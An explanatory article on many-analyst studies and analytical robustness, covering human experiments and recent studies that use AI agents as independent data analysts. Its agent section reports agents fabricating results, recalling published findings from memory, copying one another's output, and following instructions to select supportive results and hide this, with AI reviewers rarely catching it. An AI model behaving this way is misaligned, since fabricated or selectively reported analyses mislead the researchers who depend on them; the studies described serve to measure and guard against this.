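# Which conclusions about AI survive when many independent analysts tackle one question

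## What it means for a conclusion to survive independent analysis

In a many-analyst study, several teams separately answer the same research question with the same data. Researchers run these studies to find out how much a conclusion depends on the evidence and how much on who analysed it. An ordinary study cannot show this, because only one team analyses the data and reports one result. For questions that no dataset can yet settle, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, researchers use related methods: forecasting tournaments, expert panels, and joint projects between people who disagree.

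Data do exist on how long a task an AI agent can complete half the time. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help.) *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes one way to measure this. METR gives each agent a large set of tasks and records whether it succeeds. A task's length is the time a person would need for it. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon".

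Two competent teams could take the same records and report different time horizons. The standard curve assumes that an agent almost never fails a very short task, but agents sometimes do, and a few of these failures can change the slope of the whole curve. A second team might prefer a curve that allows for occasional failure at any length, or a rolling average that assumes no shape. It might leave out public tasks, in case they were in an agent's training data. It might also distrust the task lengths, because some come from timing people and others are researchers' estimates. The longest lengths are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

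Each of these decisions is an analytic choice, meaning a decision on which competent analysts can differ. An analytic choice is different from a mistake. Until March 2026, METR's model contained an extra term that made its curves too shallow, and METR corrected this error, but a choice between two reasonable curves can't be corrected in the same way. An analytic choice is also different from a change of question. A team that reports the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time has chosen a different estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, so its result doesn't contradict anyone else's.

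In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) list an ambiguous research question among the main sources of variation between analysts, along with measurement, data preparation, the choice of model and undiscovered errors. Their project is one of several in which human teams reached different answers from the same data. Such projects examine analytical robustness, which is whether different analyses of the same data agree. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers, and it replicates if the same analysis gives a similar result on new data. Aczel and colleagues point out that a replication deliberately repeats the original analysis or something very close to it. A finding can therefore replicate many times and still depend on the original analytic choices.

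### Four tests

A conclusion can survive in at least four senses, and passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

The most familiar test is whether several analysts working separately reach the same conclusion. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) calls this "concordant objectivity" and likens it to polling observers, without discussion, to see whether their judgments match. The number of conclusions that count as robust depends on whether a study requires agreement from every team or only from most. Agreement makes it unlikely that one analyst's quirk produced the result, but it gives much less protection against a bias that all the analysts share. Douglas warns that a group illusion is always possible.

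A conclusion can also survive argument, in which people who doubt it attack it and its defenders reply. Douglas calls this "interactive objectivity". Argument can expose a bad assumption that a poll would miss, since analysts who work apart never see each other's reasons. But someone has to be inclined to question the assumption, and a group of like-minded people may not be. Once analysts have persuaded one another, their agreement no longer counts as several independent judgments, which is a good reason to collect separate answers before the argument starts.

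A conclusion should also hold when the question is asked differently. An organiser can ask for the probability that something happens by 2040, or for the year in which it will happen, and compare the answers. If they conflict, this is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or how the answer must be given. A conclusion can fail this test even when analysts agree closely, because they may all have answered the same misleading question. The nearest idea in Douglas is "convergent objectivity", in which several methods lead to the same result. Its strength depends on how independent the methods are, so two wordings that contain the same ambiguous term are a weak check on each other.

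The last test is whether the conclusion proves correct once the event happens or fails to happen, or better data arrive. This test compares a judgment with the world rather than with other judgments, so it can expose an error that everybody made. It is often unavailable, though. For example, a forecast about 2100 can't be checked in time to inform decisions now. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the 30% estimate may still have been right.

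### Direction, size and significance

Teams can also agree on one part of a result and disagree on another. Suppose two teams estimate the percentage difference between a newer agent's time horizon and an older agent's. The direction of the result is whether the newer agent's horizon is longer or shorter, and the size is how large the difference is.

By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) defines the p-value as the probability of observing an effect at least as large as the estimated one if there were no effect. In large samples, an estimate is significant if it is at least roughly twice its standard error, the typical amount by which the estimate would vary from one sample to the next.

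The pairs of results below are invented. Standard errors are in brackets, and two estimates count as the same size if they are within five percentage points of each other.

| Team A | Team B | Same direction? | Same size? | Same verdict on significance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 (20) | +15 (10) | Yes | No | No |
| +20 (8) | +20 (12) | Yes | Yes | No |
| +30 (10) | −50 (20) | No | No | Yes |
| +2 (0.9) | −1 (2) | No | Yes | No |

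Suppose two teams both estimate an effect of 20%, but only one estimate is precise enough to be statistically significant. A reader who looked only at significance would count the teams as disagreeing. The same reader would count two teams with significant estimates of +30% and −50% as agreeing, even though they found effects in opposite directions.

Aczel and colleagues assessed numerical results and conclusions separately. They treated two numerical results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other on Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. They sorted conclusions into three categories: the same as the original, no effect or inconclusive, and opposite to the original. The middle category matters because a team that finds no statistically significant effect has not shown that the effect is absent.

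The significance threshold is also a convention. Menkveld and colleagues reserve "significance" for p-values below 0.5% and call the 5% level weak significance. Under their rule, the estimate of −50% in the table would be only weakly significant, even with the same data.

The part of a result that needs to survive depends on how the result will be used. Someone choosing between two agents may need analysts to agree only on which is better, while a regulator whose rules apply above a certain time horizon needs them to agree on how long an agent's horizon is.

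### Sampling error and non-standard error

An estimate might have come out differently for two reasons. The first is that the data are a sample. If METR had happened to choose other tasks, the same method would have given a somewhat different time horizon. The standard error measures this sampling error. The second is that another team might have analysed the same data differently. Menkveld and colleagues call the spread of estimates across teams that analysed the same data "nonstandard error", and describe it as "erratic as opposed to erroneous" because no method is right in an absolute sense. It would be zero if every team agreed on a single best method.

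In their framework, team j's estimate is the sum of two terms:

X_j = e_j + ε_j

Here e_j is the value team j's method would converge to with unlimited data, and ε_j is its sampling error. A larger sample shrinks ε_j towards zero but doesn't reduce the differences between teams' e_j values, so more data of the same kind will not remove non-standard error.

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) combines the two sources by adding their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). If a standard error of 3 percentage points and a non-standard error of 4 are independent, the total error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. For an estimate of 8 points, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 with sampling error alone, but from about −2 to 18 with both errors, so it no longer excludes zero.

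Holzmeister and colleagues call the ratio of the total to the standard error the heterogeneity factor. Here it is 5/3, so a team would have to multiply its standard error by about 1.7 to allow for the choices that other teams might have made. The unadjusted standard error is appropriate for the result of one particular analysis, while the larger figure applies to the average result of all the analyses that a competent team could have defended. Holzmeister and colleagues argue for the larger figure, and they have a point, because few readers care about an effect only as one particular model measures it.

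Both inputs to the sum must be standard deviations. Menkveld and colleagues instead report non-standard error as an interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, because a few extreme estimates can dominate a standard deviation. For a bell-shaped distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so if the 4 in the example were an interquartile range, the total would be about 4.2. The rule also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they always moved together, they would add up to 7.

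### Why independence matters

Teams that analyze the same dataset can all be misled by its quirks. If the tasks happen to suit one agent, every team is likely to overestimate that agent's time horizon. The spread between teams reveals little of this shared error, and twenty teams in close agreement may all be wrong by a similar amount. Shared errors can also come from analysts' common training or assumptions, or from the wording of the question. Agreement that results from a shared error is not evidence that the conclusion is true.

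A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that n analysts are equally reliable and that the errors of any two of them correlate at r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The effective number of independent analysts is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a paper on panels of language models that grade text. The formula follows from splitting each analyst's error into a part shared by all analysts and a part specific to that analyst. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance. Averaging over n analysts divides the variance of the individual part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n times that of one analyst. The effective number is one divided by this factor.

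With r = 0.5, 20 analysts are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Adding 80 more raises that only to 1.98, and no number of analysts can raise it above 1/r, which is 2. At r = 0.1, the original 20 would count as about 6.9, so reducing r can help far more than adding analysts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on its precision "tend to be remarkably low".

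The formula assumes that all pairs of analysts are about equally correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, stress that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average correlation. If ten of the 20 analysts come from one laboratory and make identical errors, while the other ten are independent, the average correlation is about 0.24 and the effective number is about 3.6. But an organiser who knew about the laboratory could count its members as one analyst and have 11 independent estimates.

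Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the classic result on voting, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if every voter is independent and more likely right than wrong. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

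In practice, the hardest problem is finding r, the correlation between analysts' errors. Agreement between their answers is not enough to measure it, since analysts may agree because they are all correct. Measuring r requires questions with known answers. For an open question about AI, there may be no such questions that are similar enough, and the formula is then more useful as a warning than as a calculation.

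### Forecasts and how to score them

Many judgments about AI are probability forecasts, which give the chance of a specified event, usually by a specified date, as a number between 0% and 100%. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that some other event happens.

Organisers often summarise a group's answers by the median, the middle answer when all are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people put the chance of an event at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 90%, the median is 3% and the mean is about 21%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but a reader who sees only the median won't know that someone in the group expects the event to happen.

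Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule can measure a forecast's accuracy. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A person who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.16 from saying so and 0.20 from exaggerating to 100%.

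Scores of this kind also made it possible to identify superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The term comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, the winning strategy was to pick the top performers each year and put them together in elite teams. Superforecasters' reputation therefore rests on the outcome test, but for questions about geopolitics rather than AI.

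## Experiments that give many research teams the same data

The best-known many-analyst study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Every team received the same records, which covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

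The organisers expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference to the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for players with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect.

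The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely imprecise. The 95% interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and 27 of the 29 were above 1, so the teams agreed on direction much more than you would guess from the count of significant results. That count is also a poor guide to the size of the estimates. One team that estimated a ratio of 1.03 was counted as finding an effect because its interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05, while a team that estimated 1.28 was counted as finding none because its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13.

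The teams differed most visibly in their covariates, the variables a model accounts for besides the one of interest. All of them accounted for the number of games played, but they otherwise used 21 different combinations of covariates, such as a player's position, height or club. They also fitted different kinds of model. The median estimate was 1.21 among teams that used linear models and 1.34 among those that used logistic models, which suit yes-or-no outcomes.

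These differences persisted even though the teams, after first working alone, read and criticised one another's methods and could revise their own. They did not see one another's results at that stage. Later, one team leader noticed that adding a player's club and league might explain why some teams found nothing significant. The records gave only each player's current club and league, although many of the red cards dated from earlier in his career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to run their models again without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

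### Brain scans, financial markets and immigration

Analysts of brain scans make many decisions between the raw data and the answer. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses about brain activity. No two teams processed the data in the same way, and their verdicts varied considerably. Teams sometimes reached different verdicts even when their intermediate maps of brain activity were strongly correlated. When the organisers combined the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

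In the finance experiment by Menkveld and colleagues, 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same trading records for a European stock-index future. Non-standard errors, the variation in estimates from one team to another, were sizeable, and the participants underestimated them. An analyst's own sense of how far colleagues would agree may therefore be too optimistic.

The immigration experiment produced the most pessimistic conclusion. Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*, had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions varied widely, with estimates on both sides of zero. The organisers recorded each team's decisions and tried to use them to explain the spread, but more than 90% of the variance in the numerical results remained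 unexplained.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) stated their objection in the title of a letter to the journal, *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*. When an effect is close to zero, small differences in method can push estimates to either side of zero. Teams may then appear to disagree about the effect's direction while agreeing that any effect is small. In their *Reply to Mathur et al*, the experiment's principal investigators conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They also reported that the share of a team's results that were statistically significant explained 25% of the variation in teams' conclusions, far more than any other variable. The teams seem to have relied on statistical significance to interpret their results.

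### One hundred published claims

The organisers of all four experiments may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to differ. Aczel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by sampling published research. They started with a stratified random sample of 600 articles published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences. From these they selected 100 studies whose data they could obtain and which made a claim they could link to a single statistical test. At least five people re-analysed the data behind each claim. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses.

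Analysts chose studies that suited their expertise and worked alone. Each received the data, the claim and the original article. They first ran any analyses they liked and drew a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. After submitting it, they received a second task, which was to produce one estimate that the organisers could compare with the original. For this task the organisers sometimes specified which cases to include, but they never prescribed a statistical method. Other volunteers assessed whether the methods in the re-analyses were acceptable and whether the conclusions followed.

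The conclusions were fairly stable. About 74% of the re-analyses supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, wrongly describes the analysts' conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones, even though it reports further down that most re-analyses confirmed the original studies.

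Only 34 of the 100 claims held for every analyst who examined them, while 39 held for more than 80% of their analysts and 80 held for more than half. Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of analysts grows. If every re-analysis had the same independent 74% chance of supporting the original claim, five analysts would all support it about 22% of the time, and ten would all support it about 5% of the time. The observed 34% is higher than 22%, which suggests that some claims are robust and the disagreements cluster around others.

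Analysts agreed much less about the size of effects. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to standard deviations (Cohen's d). Of the 396 estimates they could convert and compare, 34% were within 0.05 of the original result, which is three quarters of a point on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every estimate was that close in only five of 95 studies.

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict, and a difference that small would not matter for many purposes. But even with a fairly generous tolerance of 0.20, or three IQ points, only 57% of the estimates matched the original, and all of the estimates matched in only 22 of the 95 studies. Some of the remaining spread may come from the conversion, which relies on assumptions that do not suit every kind of analysis.

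The new estimates also tended to be smaller. The mean effect was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the re-analyses, while the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original authors had leaned towards larger effects, the re-analysts towards smaller ones, or both. Selection probably contributed, because every claim in the sample rested on a statistically significant result, and an analysis that happens to give a large estimate is more likely to be significant and to be published.

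The design could have biased the level of agreement in either direction. The analysts had read the original article, which may have drawn them towards its method. The organisers also removed studies whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce with the published procedure, and these might have been less robust too. Both would make published research look more stable than it is. But researchers have an incentive to say something new, so some analysts may have looked for a different result. Some re-analyses may also have contained mistakes, which would count as differences in judgment.

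Five analysts per question are too few to reveal the full range of defensible answers. The organisers chose five because they thought they could recruit at most 500 analysts in total, a constraint that matters less when AI agents do the analysis.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

Many readers have concluded from these experiments that a finding depends on who did the analysis. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl dispute this for the red-card study. They argue that its question was so vague that the 29 teams interpreted it in at least four ways.

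On a purely descriptive reading, the question is whether players with darker skin receive more red cards, and an analyst should compare players without adjusting for anything else. Most teams instead asked whether referees discriminate, so they needed to adjust for other reasons why players might receive different numbers of red cards, such as position, since defenders get more of them. Some teams looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards, whatever the reason, and a few tried unusual methods to see what would turn up. These approaches estimate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same number from each.

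Auspurg and Brüderl defined the question as one about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, trying every combination of the analytic choices they considered reasonable. Their 486 models had a median odds ratio of 1.28, very close to the teams' median of 1.31. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Most of that gap comes from the teams' two extreme estimates, 2.88 and 2.93. Without them, the teams' standard deviation is about 0.18, still about three times that of the models. All 486 models gave an odds ratio above 1, but only about two thirds of the results were statistically significant, so significance depended on the analytic choices even when the question was precise.

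A multiverse analysis by one pair of researchers can show only so much about disagreement between teams, because the pair decides which choices are reasonable and other experts might decide differently. In a related dispute, Auspurg argued that results become more reliable when analysts consider only "justified" models. *Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) responds that experts disagree about what counts as justified, and that a widely used type of model that Auspurg favours can increase bias.

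A narrow spread of estimates does not make them right either. The football records do not include how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. If players with darker skin played more, they had more chances to receive a red card, and all 486 models would share the resulting error. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that a missing factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make a typical estimate statistically insignificant. They think that such a factor probably exists, and that better data would show no racial bias.

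In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) tested the criticism by asking 146 human teams to estimate how a US immigration programme affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. The programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, lets some people who came to the country as children stay and work. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The first time, they had to use data from a large national survey but could choose almost any design. The second time, the organisers specified which groups to compare. The third time, the organisers also supplied a cleaned dataset.

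| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle half of estimates, weighted by precision (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Width of the middle half, unweighted (percentage points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation, unweighted (percentage points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate, unweighted (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
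| Width of the middle half of sample sizes (observations) | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

Specifying the design did not narrow the spread of estimates. Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute this largely to teams not fully following the instructions. All the teams had the same written definition of the group affected by the programme, but the middle half of them put anywhere from about 6,000 to 16,000 observations in it.

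The estimates moved closer together only when the teams also shared cleaned data. Even then, only those in the middle of the distribution converged. Extreme estimates remained, from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65, and the reduction in variance was not statistically significant. Practice may also have contributed, because every team did the three tasks in the same order. The evidence that data cleaning matters is therefore only suggestive, although the near-complete agreement on sample size in the last round is hard to explain otherwise.

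Sharing the cleaned data also raised the median estimate from about 3 percentage points to 5. The organisers' version may well have been more accurate than the data most teams had prepared themselves. But if the organisers had made a mistake, every team would have inherited it, and their closer agreement would have been misleading.

### Analysts' beliefs and political views

In the red-card study, neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences between teams' results. Breznau and colleagues likewise found that researchers' expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted their results on immigration.

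Breznau later reached a different conclusion from the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). Before the researchers saw any data, the organisers had asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The paper compared their answers with 1,253 estimates from 71 teams. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed only slightly, but their more extreme results differed more. Among estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, indicating that immigration reduced support for social policies, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams.

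When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the two groups' estimates became large, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates. Five research design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The pattern persisted when they also adjusted for how strongly the researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand. A policy preference differs from a belief about what the data will show, so the two papers do not contradict each other on every point.

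Borjas and Breznau also explain that the earlier analysis found nothing because it included ideology in the same regression as the features of each team's statistical model. If ideology affects results by leading teams to choose certain models, comparing only teams with similar models removes most of its influence. Comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged would underestimate the harm of smoking for the same reason. The criticism is sound, but it does not establish that ideology had an effect.

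Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the new paper's numbers but argued that they depend on how it sorted teams by discipline. Some categories contained only one team. A model with a separate term for each category can fit such a team perfectly, whatever its politics, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. They argued that this effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored those teams, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

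A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), describes their re-analysis in more detail. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 models, and ideology had no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were the model that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. Auspurg and Brüderl also distrust the association because it is nearly absent in the raw data and appears only after adjusting for researchers' discipline. Borjas and Breznau had defended that adjustment in their paper, arguing that disciplines can influence both researchers' methods and their politics.

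Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the alleged coding error does not exist and that their conclusions stand. They added that the original paper had acknowledged its small sample.

A result that depends on leaving out four of 71 teams is fragile, whether the sorting of disciplines was an error or an analytic choice. But the 81 models without a significant effect are not 81 independent pieces of evidence against it, because the same two critics chose them and they all use the same data. The experiment has not shown that ideology influenced the results, but it included few anti-immigration teams and is probably too small to rule out a moderate influence.

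### Findings that are more likely to survive

Aczel and colleagues found the clearest difference when they compared experiments with observational studies. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held for every analyst, compared with less than a third of the claims from observational data. Individual re-analyses also reached the original conclusion more often for experiments, by 13 percentage points. A likely reason is that experimenters control how the data arise and usually record fewer variables, which leaves analysts with fewer decisions. When researchers assign people to groups at random, an analyst can often compare the groups directly, without having to decide which differences between them to adjust for, as the teams analysing the football data did. Experiments still left plenty of room for disagreement, and the comparison is exploratory because the organisers did not test it statistically.

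More data did not bring the same benefit. Estimates that matched the original and those that did not had almost the same distribution of sample sizes, as Menkveld and colleagues' framework predicts.

Expertise made no visible difference either. Analysts who rated their statistical skills more highly were no more likely to match the original result, but most rated themselves near the top of the scale, so this is weak evidence about beginners. If anything, conclusions were less stable among analyses that peer evaluators rated high quality than among those they rated medium quality. That may be chance, or more sophisticated analysts may have more methods to choose from. Only 8% of re-analyses came from people who already knew the original study, and 17% of those still reached a different conclusion.

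The evidence on peer review is mixed. In the finance experiment, estimates moved closer together as teams went through rounds of feedback. Huntington-Klein and Portner assigned reviews at random to two thirds of their researchers after each task and found no effect on the estimates. Random assignment makes this the better test of whether review causes agreement. However, the researchers did not have to revise their work, and most did not, so review by a journal that requires changes might have more effect.

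Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they analyse the data, to make published effects less inflated, because researchers could no longer pick the analysis with the most impressive result. But they do not expect it to reduce the differences between analysts. A team that commits to one method in advance still doesn't know what other reasonable methods would have shown.

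A claim about the direction of an effect is more likely to survive if the effect is large compared with the spread between teams' estimates. Most of the football estimates were far enough above 1 that using different covariates could change the size of the effect but not its direction. The immigration estimates clustered around zero, so similar differences in method could change the sign. A claim about the exact size of an effect is much harder to sustain. In the 100 published studies, about two-thirds of new analysts' estimates differed from the original by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

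## AI agents as the independent analysts

Many-analyst studies with people take a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the finance experiment by Menkveld and colleagues needed 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined labour. AI agents can now prepare data, write code, fit models and draft a report, so an organiser can run a similar experiment in about a day. The organiser can also change one feature of an analyst, such as its prior beliefs, and run the analysis again. With people, researchers can usually only compare analysts who already differ, often in several ways at once.

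### How an agent-based study works

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact estimand to report. The agent had up to an hour to explore the data, choose cases and variables, fit a model and write a report stating whether the analysis supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and rejected runs that estimated the wrong quantity or used invalid methods. This check was necessary because in pilot runs some agents had invented results and others had repeated published findings from memory. The researchers then compared the runs that passed.

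The agents analysed three datasets. The first was the football data on red cards, and the second came from METR's randomised trial of whether AI tools change how long programmers take to finish a task. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Chinese Qwen family.

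Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit, and these still disagreed widely. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Every agent had the same estimand, so ambiguity in the question can't explain all of this spread.

### How instructions change the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents different personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. One was neutral, one had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false, one had it expect the hypothesis to be true, and two had it search for supportive results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher among the agents that searched hardest than among the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on METR's trial. The agents that searched hardest also removed outliers much more often in METR's trial.

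The 66-point gap mostly shows what a determined user can get from an agent. The most extreme persona told the agent to maximise the evidence by any means and not to mention this in the report. Personas that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme persona, compared with 23% of the neutral ones, but among the runs that passed, support was still higher with the extreme persona.

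Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could change an agent's results. They gave copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs began with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose a model to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap that Borjas and Breznau had found between pro- and anti-immigration researchers. That benchmark is shaky because researchers dispute whether the human gap exists. But a smaller gap between the agents remained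 even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with the same immigration data. The researchers ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, and an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. The two studies used different AI models. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs and made each agent choose a single statistical model, which gave a belief more chance to affect the results.

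An explicit instruction to select supportive results had a much larger effect. The share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agents mostly left out the rule for turning their estimates into a verdict. Anyone who reads only the conclusion of an AI analysis could therefore be badly misled, even when the numbers are sound.

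Reviewers may not catch the problem. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of them, three to a report, and a majority passed 78%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the 40, which is about how often two reviewers would agree if they passed 86% and 78% of reports at random. The AI and the humans were similarly lenient, but there is little sign that they objected to the same reports.

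Miao and colleagues propose judging a result by how extreme it is compared with the results of other reasonable analyses. Their "m-value" is the probability that such an analysis would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one, which they estimate by having agents run many analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration fell in the most extreme 5%. This could be a sign of selective reporting, or it could mean that people used reasonable methods that the agents rarely tried.

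### One market and 150 agents

Gao and Xiao reused the design of the human finance experiment. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code about seven billion rows of trading records, from 2015 to 2024, for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each agent tested six hypotheses about changes in market efficiency, trading volume, volatility, the price impact of trades and two measures of trading costs. The agents revised their work twice, first after written reviews by other AI agents and then after reading the five top-rated reports. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

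Gao and Xiao kept the agents in separate computing environments. In trial runs without that separation, agents had found and copied one another's output.

The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on share prices. If people trade 1,000 shares at $100 each in one year and 954 shares at $111.20 each in the next, the number of shares falls by 4.6%, but their value rises from $100,000 to about $106,100, or 6.1%.

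This choice alone explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of volume. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points overall, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. Every estimate was statistically significant, regardless of its sign. The hypothesis had not specified which quantity to estimate, and averaging the answers would have produced a number that described neither dollar volume nor share volume.

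Volume was the extreme case. For the other five hypotheses, the most important choice explained between 14% and 88% of the variance. Some of these choices were purely computational. One way to measure efficiency is by the correlation between each price movement and the next. Agents that used the absolute value of this correlation found a typical rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found a fall of 0.6%.

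Peer review barely changed the spread of estimates. After reading their reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but they were no more likely to move towards the median estimate than away from it. Reading the top-rated reports reduced the spread much more, often by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure. Much of this reduction came from imitation. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been towards it.

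The agents also considered fewer methods than people did. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged this. On immigration, however, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and that Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many models per run as Codex.

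### Ten published papers

Because many of the 150 agents had repeated one another's methods, Gao and Xiao built a second system that lists the analytic choices once. One agent reproduces a paper's published estimate from its data. Another lists the options a researcher might consider. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test before any new estimates exist. Other agents run the combinations and check the code. This is a limited multiverse analysis, because it combines only the four to eight choices that seem to matter most and fixes the rest.

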